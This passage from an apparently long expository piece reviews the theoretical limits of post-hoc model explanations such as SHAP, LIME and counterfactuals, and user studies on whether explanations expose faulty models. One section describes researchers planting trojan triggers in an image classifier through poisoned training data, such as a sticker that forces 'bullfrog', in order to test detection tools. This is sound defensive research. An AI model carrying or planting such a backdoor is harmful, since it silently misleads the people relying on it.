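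The anchor search returns "high income and low debt" for both models. Every rule it could try has the same precision under f as under g, except the empty rule, which covers everybody and has a precision of 5/8 for f and 4/8 for g. The other rules can't differ because the one person whom f and g classify differently differs from the applicant in all three features, so no condition taken from her application covers that person.

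SHAP gives the same result for the two models because it averages over a difference between them. In f, adding income to a subset raises the average score by 0.10 if debt is missing and by 0.20 if debt is present. In g, it always raises the score by 0.15. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) explains that, with two features, a SHAP value contains the feature's own effect plus half of its interaction with the other feature. For income, that is 0.10 plus half of 0.10 in f, and 0.15 with no interaction in g. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives a similar example, the function X₁ + 2·X₂·X₃. At the input (1, 1, 1), the three features get equal SHAP values, although changing X₂ or X₃ moves the output twice as far as changing X₁.

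Other explanations do distinguish f from g. Partial dependence on income runs from 0.35 to 0.55 for f and from 0.30 to 0.60 for g. But a manager worried about postcodes would probably look at the postcode curve, which runs from 0.30 to 0.60 in both models. LIME gives income a different coefficient in the two models at nearly every bandwidth. The exception is the bandwidth that gives a neighbour with one changed feature a third of the applicant's weight, where all three coefficients are 0.3 for both models and only the constant differs (−0.025 for f and 0 for g).

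The quickest way to tell the models apart is to submit an application with a low income, high debt and a favoured postcode. An exact SHAP calculation already scores such an application and includes the result in the background average of 0.45, but once that score is averaged with the others, it no longer shows which model is in use.

### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a general definition. They start with what a person knows about the model before reading any explanation, for example that it is a decision tree. Call the class of all models that fit this knowledge F. The prediction for a case x₀ narrows the class, and the explanation may narrow it further:

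F_predict = all models in F that give x₀ the same output as the real model

F_explain = all models in F_predict that also fit the explanation of x₀

An explanation is informative if this second step rules out some behaviour on other inputs. Suppose we draw n other inputs at random and list the model's outputs for them. The explanation is informative if, for some n, there is a nonzero probability of drawing inputs for which a model in F_predict could produce a list that no model in F_explain could. Otherwise it is uninformative, though it may still be perfectly accurate. For example, repeating the prediction as its own explanation is completely faithful but rules out nothing.

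The loan models illustrate the idea but do not prove anything general. By this definition, the applicant's SHAP values are informative to an officer who previously knew only that the model assigns a score to each of the eight inputs. For example, they rule out the repaired model 0.2 + 0.4·I·D, which gives her postcode a SHAP value of 0. Her score and the three SHAP values give four equations in eight unknown scores, so they exclude many possible models but do not answer the manager's question. Being informative is therefore a weak requirement, and Günther and colleagues present it as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

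A proof that an explanation fails even this test has to cover every model compatible with the prediction and almost every finite sample of inputs. For each such model and sample, it has to construct another model that fits the explanation and matches the first model's outputs on the sample.

This is easiest to see for a gradient, which gives the model's slope at one point, x₀. For any smooth model and any sample of other inputs, one can bend the model inside a ball around x₀ that is too small to contain any of the sampled inputs. This can give the model any slope at x₀, including the one in the explanation, without changing its outputs on the sample. Knowing that a model is almost linear does not help if it may have tiny wiggles, because a wiggle can have any slope.

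SHAP is harder to defeat because it uses inputs from all over the space. Its values for x₀ depend only on the model's overall average and on inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. When features are continuous, a random sample almost never includes an input that shares an exact value with x₀. So a sufficiently deep decision tree can put each sampled input in its own tiny region, give it any output, and arrange the rest of the space to produce the required SHAP values. In the loan example, the person on whom f and g disagree also shares no feature value with the applicant.

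The results for tabular data are:

| Explanation | Uninformative if all one knows is that the model is | Becomes informative with |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | a differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope | known limits on the slope and on how fast the slope changes |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one feature each | a known limit on the tree's depth |
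| Anchor with precision below 1 | a tree of any depth | a known limit on the tree's depth, or a precision of exactly 1 |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | a tree of any depth, or a continuous function | a known limit on the tree's depth, or a known limit on the slope if the counterfactual's score comes with it |

A perfect anchor stays informative however complicated the model is, since it fixes the decision throughout a whole region. So does a counterfactual that really is the closest, because every nearer input must then have the original decision. Practical software seldom guarantees either. (Günther and colleagues have no separate theorem for LIME, which they count among the variants of gradient explanations.)

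A limit on the slope helps because it extends a fact about one input to nearby inputs. Suppose a bank gives a refused applicant a counterfactual in which an income of £45,000 yields a score of 0.50, and guarantees that a £1,000 change in income never changes the score by more than 0.01. If nothing else changes, the score stays above 0.45 for any income less than £5,000 from that figure. Without the guarantee, the model could decline the same person at £46,000.

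A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ end points, so it can give at most 2ᴷ different outputs and cannot fit every possible set of outputs on a large enough sample. At depth 3, the maximum is eight outputs. At depth 20, it is more than a million, and the proof needs a sample of about that size before the explanation becomes informative. An explanation with a depth limit can therefore be informative in the formal sense but have no practical value.

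Günther and colleagues prove that for the same complicated classes, any finite number of explanations is as uninformative as one, although for anchors the proof requires that the rules do not overlap. A rich enough model can satisfy each explanation in a separate tiny part of the space and behave in any way elsewhere. The explanations therefore rule out no behaviour on the sample, but they might still make some behaviours much less likely, a question Günther and colleagues leave for future work.

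### Why SHAP can fail to answer a simple question

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) start from questions people want attributions to answer, such as whether a higher income would raise a score or whether a model relies on a spurious feature. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline, and linear if the attributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of each model's attributions.

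SHAP has both properties, which correspond closely to the efficiency and additivity axioms. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) had already questioned additivity, noting that game theorists describe it as "mathematically convenient". The theorem does not cover LIME, because LIME's coefficients need not add up to the prediction.

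A small example shows how such a method can fail. Suppose incomes are spread evenly between £0 and £100,000, and income adds some amount to a credit score independently of the other features. An applicant earns £60,000. Two possible models treat income differently:

- In the first, the contribution rises steadily from 0 at no income to 1 at £100,000.
- In the second, it rises from 0.2 at no income to 0.8 at £40,000, then falls steadily to 0.2 at £100,000.

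In both models, income contributes 0.6 at £60,000 and an average of 0.5 over all incomes, so its SHAP value is +0.1. But a £1,000 raise adds 0.01 to the applicant's score in the first model and subtracts 0.01 in the second. SHAP correctly shows how far income's contribution at £60,000 is above its average, but not whether a raise would increase or decrease the score, which the applicant would like to know.

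Any rule for answering the applicant's question from the SHAP value alone, even a randomized one, receives the same +0.1 for both models, so it answers "a raise would help" with the same probability q for both. It is therefore right about the first model with probability q and about the second with probability 1 − q. A person who never saw the SHAP value could do equally well by guessing.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens with every complete and linear method when the class of models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet. No rule based on the attributions can guarantee better results than guessing for every model in such a class. A guarantee is possible if the class is simple enough. For a linear model, dividing the SHAP value by the distance from the average income gives the exact slope, here 0.1 divided by £10,000, or 0.01 per £1,000. That calculation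 would give the right slope for the first model above but the wrong one for the second.

For either model, we can answer the applicant's question with a direct query, by submitting the application again with an income of £61,000 and comparing the scores. More general questions, such as whether a feature matters anywhere in a region, take repeated queries. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once someone has stated the question precisely, repeated queries can do better than many complex attribution methods. Attributions are still more useful when nobody knows what to ask, since a query about income can't reveal a problem with postcodes.

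### How much the worst cases matter

The theorem shows that SHAP cannot guarantee better than chance across a rich class of models. It leaves open how well SHAP does on a typical model. In the house-price tests by Spieker and colleagues, for instance, SHAP's importances matched the measured effects of the features much better than guesses would have. Popular accounts tend to overstate the theorem. Kessler's *A PNAS Paper Proved SHAP Cannot Beat a Coin Flip*, for example, presents it as a proof that the explanations companies buy are mathematically impossible.

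There is also a theorem in SHAP's favour, from Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg's *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025). They studied the common practice of averaging a feature's absolute SHAP values over many cases and dropping the feature if the average is near zero. Done the usual way, this can discard a feature that the model uses. They constructed a function of two features whose data all lie on a ring. The function depends on both features, yet the SHAP value of one is zero at every point on the ring. SHAP mixes feature values from different cases, so it evaluates the function at points off the ring, where they had chosen outputs that cancel the feature's effect.

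The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values, so that the cases include combinations missing from the original data. If a feature's average is still close to zero, dropping that feature will change the predictions very little. This guarantee holds for Kernel SHAP whether or not it estimates the true SHAP values accurately. It doesn't contradict the result about finitely many explanations, because it concerns the average size of a change and allows exceptions on a small part of the space. A bank could reasonably use this procedure to check that a model makes almost no use of postcodes. If the model does use them, the procedure would not help the bank determine how.

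Defenders of post-hoc methods can object that the theorems allow absurd models. Nobody would deliberately build a tree that isolates each sampled applicant in a tiny region, and training may favour smoother functions. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* uses the term "explainability perfectionism" for refusing to use a method until researchers have defined it perfectly. It accepts many of the criticisms, but mostly as guidance for research.

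The objection has some force. An engineer who has trained hundreds of similar models may have good reason to expect a smooth one, and can conclude more from an explanation than a stranger could. But jagged models occur in practice. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows an ordinary random forest in which a small step beyond a counterfactual brings back the original decision. A person who receives only the counterfactual can't tell whether the model behaves this way.

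They propose putting the missing information on an "explanation card" alongside the explanation. For a decision tree trained on German credit data, the card for a refused applicant recommends savings of 100 marks. It adds that the advice holds for any larger amount, but only as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that a change of job could alter the decision. They prove that a counterfactual is informative if it comes with a region in which it stays valid. SHAP values are informative if they come with a region in which they vary little enough.

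Another of their cards concerns a doctor who uses SHAP to understand a model of heart disease. The doctor might plot the SHAP value of age for 50 similar patients, see it rise with age, and conclude that the model would give a particular patient a higher risk if the patient were older. In one of their examples, the patient's predicted risk instead falls with age, because the SHAP values of other features change as well. This cannot happen in an additive model, where each feature contributes separately. To warn the doctor, the card shows the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when only age is varied for each patient in the region. If the two are far apart, the doctor should ignore the plot.

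This is a sensible repair, but the card answers the doctor's question through direct queries, and the SHAP plot only suggests which feature to query. A limit on a model's slope likewise has to come from how its developers built it or from tests of its behaviour, because an explanation contains no evidence of its own stability.

Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for all inputs only if it is already simple. Jessica Hullman (2023), in *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it*, reports a talk in which their co-author Ulrike von Luxburg compared this to research on clustering, which sorts data into groups. Researchers could prove that a clustering algorithm worked only under assumptions so strong that anyone could have seen the groups by looking at the data.

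The theorems require only limits on things like slope and curvature, so a model can be "simple" in the conjecture's sense without being simple enough to read. A network with thousands of inputs can change smoothly everywhere and still be impossible for a person to follow. Explanations are useful for such models, provided that someone has established the smoothness and tells the reader about it. If "simple" did mean readable, the conjecture would make post-hoc methods unnecessary, and Rudin's advice to use the readable model would be hard to reject.

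### From the model to the world

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that however accurate a model is and however faithful its explanation, the explanation doesn't show what causes the outcomes the model predicts. If an explanation shows that low debt raised an applicant's score, for example, a bank can't conclude from this that low debt makes people repay. Reliability is how well the model's predictions match outcomes, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. Neither involves the causes of the outcomes, so the two together can't show what those causes are.

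They work through three cases, starting with neural networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources. Heat maps showed that they relied partly on laterality markers, which label the left and right sides of the body. Swapping the markers between images changed the output, confirming that the networks used them. The markers predicted the disease only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

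Testing at other hospitals exposed that fault, but it can't expose a misleading feature that predicts the disease in every available population. Oh and Jin suggest that the way staff position patients for the X-ray might be such a feature. If sick patients are always positioned one way and healthy patients another, a model that relies on position will have the same test results as one that relies on the lungs. More data of the same kind won't distinguish the two models, so someone has to deliberately alter an image or find a ward where staff position everyone alike.

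The bank could be in the same position with f and g. If nobody with a low income, high debt and a favoured postcode has ever applied, the two models would have made the same decision in every past case. The bank could find out which model it has by testing it on an invented application of this kind, but it would need evidence from outside both the model and its explanation to learn whether such a person repays.

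In Oh and Jin's last case, the model agrees with the world on every possible input. They argue that the gap remains even then, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. One model might work through the same steps as the disease, while another reaches the same answers through different steps. Both would be perfectly reliable and could have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist with the first model would reach a true conclusion, but only by luck, since the same evidence would have supported a false one if she had the second.

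A researcher could try to avoid this by allowing only models whose structure matches known causes. Oh and Jin reply that the knowledge of those causes then comes from the researcher, who built it into the model before training. They still see a scientific use for explanations, which can suggest how a phenomenon might work. Researchers can then test those suggestions against theory or by experiment.

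When features are correlated, two faithful explanations can easily point to different causes. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when the correlation is strong, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it puts every feature in order. In their example, a lender trains a credit model 20 times on the same data with different random seeds, and SHAP can rank annual income first about half the time and debt-to-income ratio first the other half. They found such instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. Each ranking may accurately describe its own model, but they can't all be right about which feature matters more in the world.

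The type of model also affects the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) shows that a linear model and a tree-based model can make identical predictions on held-out data but have SHAP values with different structures. The linear model can't represent an interaction, so its SHAP values can't contain one. The analyst's choice of model may therefore determine whether the explanation shows that income matters more for people with low debt.

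Researchers often use explanations of a model to draw conclusions about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. Some inferred what customers want in a smartphone or what satisfies hotel guests. In simulations where the true relationships were linear and known, explanations of accurate models typically failed to match them, and often got even the direction of an effect wrong.

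Part of this failure comes from misreading SHAP. A SHAP value reflects both what the feature does and where the case lies relative to the average, so the applicant's −0.15 for postcode does not mean that favoured postcodes lower the score. Ragodos and colleagues found that dividing SHAP values by the distance from the mean brought them closer to the true effects but did not remove the mismatch. They recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses about data, then testing those hypotheses with other methods.

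A bank that only needs accurate predictions could accept all of this and keep using its model, as long as its future applicants resemble its past ones. The causes matter when conditions change, as they did for the X-ray networks at new hospitals. The heat maps for those networks showed laterality markers just as they showed cloudy patches in the lungs. Someone who knew what the markers were could have seen the problem before the networks were used outside the first hospital.

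## Whether explanations help people find a model's faults

Explanations exposed a fault in the X-ray networks. To find out how often this happens, researchers have planted faults in models and asked people to judge the models using explanations. Their results can replace some of the invented figures in the earlier Bayes calculation.

### Experiments in which explanations exposed a bad model

The best-known evidence for these methods comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever a picture had snow or a light background at the bottom.

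Twenty-seven graduate students, all of whom had taken a course in machine learning, saw the classifier's answers for ten new pictures. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations and answered again.

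| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations lowered trust in a model that deserved very little, as a good audit should. But the experiment had no control group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, and the model's two mistakes already suggested that it relied on snow. Ribeiro and colleagues also concede that the sample was small. More importantly, every student judged a bad classifier, so the experiment doesn't show whether the explanations would also have lowered trust in a sound one.

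In another experiment, participants had to choose between a better and a worse model. Both models classified newsgroup posts as being about Christianity or atheism. One learned from the raw posts and relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The other learned from posts from which the researchers had removed many such words.

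| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on separate web pages about religion |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on raw posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse classifier did better on the held-out posts. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people online who knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts. Each person saw explanations of both classifiers' predictions for six posts, with at most six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The experiment had four versions with 100 people in each, and participants did well in all of them. They did best with LIME explanations of posts that an algorithm had selected to cover the most important words. A cruder method, which deletes influential words until the prediction changes, also worked well, so some of the benefit came from just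 seeing influential words.

Other online participants then improved the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. Each round took a participant about 3.6 minutes. After three rounds, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the participants had never seen. This is probably the strongest result for the methods, because laypeople repaired a fault that the test score did not show. Testing on the web pages would also have revealed the fault, but a developer may not have such data or know that she needs it.

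A much larger study, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025), recruited 818 people, most with little or no experience of machine learning, and included a fairer model for comparison. The less fair model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex to recommend loans, and in a test set it recommended them for 24% of the men and 1.4% of the women. Each participant saw seven decisions with explanations in one format, such as LIME's bar chart, a SHAP plot or an anchor. People who understood the explanations better perceived more bias, and people who perceived more bias trusted the model less.

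In one of their experiments, some participants instead saw a model that the researchers had constrained to approve men and women at similar rates, and likewise older and younger people. These participants perceived less bias and trusted the model more. Trust therefore depended on the model's quality, much as Jacovi and Miller's test for warranted trust requires. The effect was modest, at 0.44 standard deviations. If trust scores followed a bell curve, a random participant who saw the fairer model would report more trust than a random participant who saw the biased one about 62% of the time.

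It is unclear how much the explanations contributed to this, because every group had them. The seven decisions included a man and a woman who differed only in sex, and the original model gave only one of them a loan. That would look suspicious even without an explanation. Kaufman and colleagues also point out that bias against women is a familiar problem with AI, so seeing "sex" in the list may have been enough to make people suspicious. Some participants considered even the fairer model discriminatory for this reason.

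Participants also perceived less bias and trusted the same model slightly more when the researchers added plots that appeared as the mouse moved over a feature. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) reports a related effect of the display in a small study where people looked for bias in hate-speech classifiers. Occlusion, which hides parts of the input and records how the output changes, was among the most helpful methods. It helped more when the display showed only how much each word mattered than when it also showed the direction of the effect.

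### Faults that nobody suspects

Snow, message headers and sex are easy to recognise as bad reasons once an explanation shows them. In simulations for the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues assumed that users could identify every untrustworthy feature they saw. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied what happens when users have no particular fault in mind.

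They planted spurious features in three sets of images: hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of dogs sorted by breed. The features were a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. For example, they pasted the tag onto the hand X-rays of all pre-pubertal children, so that a network could learn to recognise this group by the tag. To test whether a network relied on the feature, they added it to images from other groups and counted how often the prediction switched. They called a network spurious if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time and normal if it switched less than 10%.

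They then compared heat maps using a similarity score that is near 0 for unrelated images and is considered high above 0.75. When networks that relied on the tag were shown tagged hand X-rays, the heat maps matched the tag's location with scores between 0.65 and 0.81, so an engineer who already suspected the tag could have confirmed that it mattered. For networks that relied on the blur, the scores were only 0.13 to 0.21. The heat maps also gave false alarms. With one gradient method, the score for tagged dog photographs was 0.71 when the network relied on the tag and 0.76 when it ignored the tag.

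In the accompanying user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues warned one group about possible spurious features and told the other group nothing. Some participants saw heat maps from SmoothGrad, and some saw only the predictions. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how sensitive a network is to a concept that the user supplies, such as stripes. A fourth set of participants saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction. The median ratings were:

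| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning or an explanation, participants were as willing to recommend the spurious model as the normal one. Those shown SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations rated the spurious model a point lower than those shown none, but still at the middle of the scale. The only group to reject it had both a warning and TCAV. The differences are small and the ratings look noisy, since warned participants without explanations rated the spurious model above the normal one. Still, a hospital that installed any model its staff did not reject would have installed the faulty one in most of these conditions.

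None of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested is model-agnostic. The heat maps came from four gradient methods, TCAV uses a network's internal activations, and ranking the training images requires gradients and the training data. The results therefore aren't direct evidence about LIME or Kernel SHAP, but two of the difficulties would remain. No method can highlight a tag in an image that doesn't contain one, and LIME's greyed-out patches are as unsuitable for revealing a blur as they were for a sepia tint.

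*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown spurious features, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. The figures from Adebayo and colleagues are consistent with that view. On hand X-rays without the tag, three of the four gradient methods produced only weakly similar heat maps for the spurious and normal networks, with similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39, so the heat maps reflected some of the difference between the networks. However, an engineer with a single network has no normal network to compare it with.

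People can also overlook a fault because they have too much else to look at. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, slightly worse than predicting a pass for everybody. They showed 83 people its predictions for eight candidates, with different amounts of information, all of it correct. One group saw little more than the candidates' profiles and the predictions. Another also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those statistics plus charts of each candidate's features and descriptions of similar candidates.

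In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender. Fewer did in the other two groups, and trust was highest in the group that saw everything. Across all three groups, only three people partly identified what the model relied on, and nobody identified it fully. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have revealed the model's dependence on race and gender, so the experiment is not evidence against SHAP. It suggests that a bank should be wary of surrounding a useful explanation with impressive charts unrelated to the fault.

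### How data scientists use the tools

Professionals might be expected to do better than people recruited online. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP to explain a model made of many decision trees. The other six had a generalized additive model, an inherently interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers had built six common problems into the task:

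| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Some high earners' ages replaced by the average, so that predictions jumped at 38 | 4 of 11 |
| The same type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two columns, which split its importance | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| A model trained on 1994 data considered for use today | 10 of 11 |
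| Too few examples to work out how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

The researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem, and their questions directed people to the relevant features. Even so, the average participant noticed only about two and a half of the six problems. The two that most people caught required common sense more than any plot. The data scientists noticed the other four in 11 of 44 possible cases, or 25%. This is close to the 20% assumed in the Bayes calculation, but it comes from very few people and covers faulty data as well as faulty models.

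Several participants saw the evidence but explained it away. One noticed that being 38 had the greatest positive influence on predicted income and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, using the same data and tools, and asked what the score axis of each plot represented. Only 5.6% accurately described the axis for explanations of single predictions, and 1.9% did for each of the other two kinds of plot. About half didn't understand the axes at all. Two thirds still rated the model as more ready for use than not.

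About half the participants unknowingly received false explanations, in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names to put the least important features at the top. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, so the content of the explanations had some effect. But they were no more likely to mention suspicions about the model, and they were just as willing to put it into use.

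People read the interpretable model's plots more accurately and with less effort than SHAP's. But using it did not prevent the mistakes, and the participant who accepted the jump at 38 was using it. Rudin's advice to choose a readable model therefore helps only if someone reads the model critically. Experience seemed to help with that, since people who had worked with machine learning for longer rated the model less ready.

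### Judging the tools by the faults they find

The computer scientist Stephen Casper argues in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* that researchers should approach interpretability as engineers and build tools that help with real problems. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) observe that interpretability tools have uncovered comparatively few previously unknown faults. They propose testing each tool by planting faults in a model and seeing whether the tool helps people find them.

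The planted faults are trojans, which make a model give a particular wrong answer when its input contains a trigger. The researchers put 12 trojans into an image classifier by altering a small fraction of its training data. A smiley-face sticker, for example, made the classifier answer "bullfrog" about 96% of the time. Ordinary testing can easily miss such faults, because normal test images rarely contain the triggers and accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

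They first tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a trigger patch, which gave the methods an advantage. They measured how well each method's heat map matched the patch, and compared the result with that of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the model. Six of the methods only need to query the model: LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Shapley value sampling, feature ablation and feature permutation. Occlusion was the only method of the 16 that consistently beat the edge detector. LIME and several others beat it slightly on average, but Kernel SHAP did not.

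These results are poor, but the query-only methods did better than the rest. Five of the six beat the edge detector on average, compared with one of the ten gradient methods. The discouraging results from Adebayo and colleagues may therefore somewhat understate how useful model-agnostic methods are. The measure is also strict, because a heat map that highlights only part of a smiley face might still alert a person to the fault.

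Casper and colleagues also tested nine methods that generate images of possible triggers from scratch, so the user needs no example of the fault. They asked 1,000 people to pick the real trigger from eight options, where guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. People averaged no more than 50% correct with any single method. Casper and colleagues caution that they used only 12 trojans and that a tool that misses them may be useful elsewhere. But models tend to learn trojans very strongly, so real faults may be harder to find.

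### Rejecting a model and approving one

An explanation that highlights something absurd gives a developer a specific suspicion to check. If LIME highlights the snow behind a wolf, she can put snow behind a husky and see whether the classifier's answer changes. If it does, she has good grounds to reject the classifier, even if LIME is inaccurate in other respects. She should run this check before rejecting a model, because heat maps also highlighted the hospital tag for networks that ignored it.

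An explanation that shows nothing odd gives the reader no comparable check to run. The model may be sound, but the examples may not include what triggers the fault, or the fault may be something the method cannot depict, such as a blur. The reader may also have seen the evidence and found an innocent reason for it, as the data scientist did with age 38. As in the Bayes calculation, seeing nothing odd is more reassuring about faults that people usually find. With LIME, 25 of 27 students named the snow, so similar readers who saw no sign of it in similar pictures would have fair evidence that a classifier did not rely on snow, but they would have learned very little about its other possible faults.

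A bank could measure how well its own staff find faults using explanations. It could train several loan models, plant a fault such as the postcode bonus in half of them, and ask officers to sort the sound models from the faulty ones using only the explanations. The bank could then decide how much weight to give the officers' approval, based on the share of faulty models they caught and the share of sound ones they wrongly rejected. Those rates would hold only for faults similar to the planted ones, which the bank would have to think of in advance.

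## What explanations do to trust, reliance and decisions

Bank officers who use a model have to decide whether to follow its recommendation on each application. An explanation might help them decide even if it never revealed a fault in the model as a whole. To test this, researchers usually give one group of people a model's recommendations, give another group the same recommendations with explanations, and compare their decisions.

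### Five measures

Stated trust is what people say about the model, and confidence is how sure they are of their own decisions. Agreement with correct advice is how often they follow the model when it is right. Recovery is how often they reach the right answer when the model is wrong. Accuracy is the share of all their decisions that are right. If the model is right with probability p, agreement with correct advice is a, and recovery is r, then

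accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r

An experiment that only counts how often people follow the model does not separate correct recommendations from incorrect ones. In a hypothetical example, a loan model is right about 70 of 100 applications, and an officer reviews 100 similar applications with explanations and another 100 without.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations followed | 56 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
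| Wrong recommendations overruled | 15 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| All recommendations followed | 71 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 71 of 100 | 71 of 100 |

With explanations, the officer follows the model's recommendations 14 more times. Seven of those recommendations are right and seven are wrong, so she makes no more correct decisions than she did without explanations. A bank could easily mistake her increased reliance on the model for success.

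Accuracy can also mislead when the model is very good. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time. An officer who follows 80% of its correct recommendations and overrules half of its wrong ones is right 78.5% of the time. If anything persuaded her to follow every recommendation, even an explanation with no content, her accuracy would rise to 95%, although she would have stopped telling good advice from bad. Some researchers therefore choose questions so that the AI gets about 40% or 50% of them wrong.

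### Self-reports and proxy tasks

Experiments with real decisions are expensive, so researchers often use cheaper substitutes. They ask people how much they trust the model, or give them a proxy task of using the explanation to predict the model's answer. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) checked whether these substitutes give the same results as real decisions.

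Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients, and its judgements were correct for three quarters of the meals. It explained each judgement with either four photographs of meals it considered similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In another, 102 people made their own decisions about the meals, most of them with the AI's help.

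The two experiments gave opposite results for trust. Of the people who predicted the AI's answers, 58% trusted it more with the photographs. Of those who made their own decisions with both kinds of explanation, 65% trusted it more with the ingredient lists. But when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with photographs and only 48% with lists. A developer who chose the explanation that users trusted most would have picked the one that was worse for catching errors.

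Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people avoid mental effort when they can. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, which is the proxy task, but they can decide about a meal without reading it. In a further study, 11 people thought aloud while making their own decisions, and eight preferred the photographs, as people had in the proxy task. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention.

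Explanations improved decisions in this experiment. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone, and 74% with recommendations and explanations. However, only 19 people saw recommendations alone, and someone who always followed the AI would have been right 75% of the time.

### SHAP in risk and fraud reviews

A larger experiment with SHAP itself had less favourable results. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets, covering pregnancy risks, two kinds of credit, personal incomes and real card payments.

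Reviewers saw the model's risk score and the details of the case. In most reviews they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest SHAP values and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". In a control condition, they saw no explanation. The eight versions of SHAP differed only in how they filled in missing features, and the screen layout was the same for all of them. Reviewers marked each case as risky or not, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The analysis adjusted for case difficulty and reviewer experience.

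The table gives odds ratios, and a ratio above 1 means higher odds. The accuracy and confidence ratios are relative to no explanation, and the clarity ratios are relative to the average explanation.

| How SHAP filled in missing features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
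| Values from other cases, taken together (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Values from other cases, each feature separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
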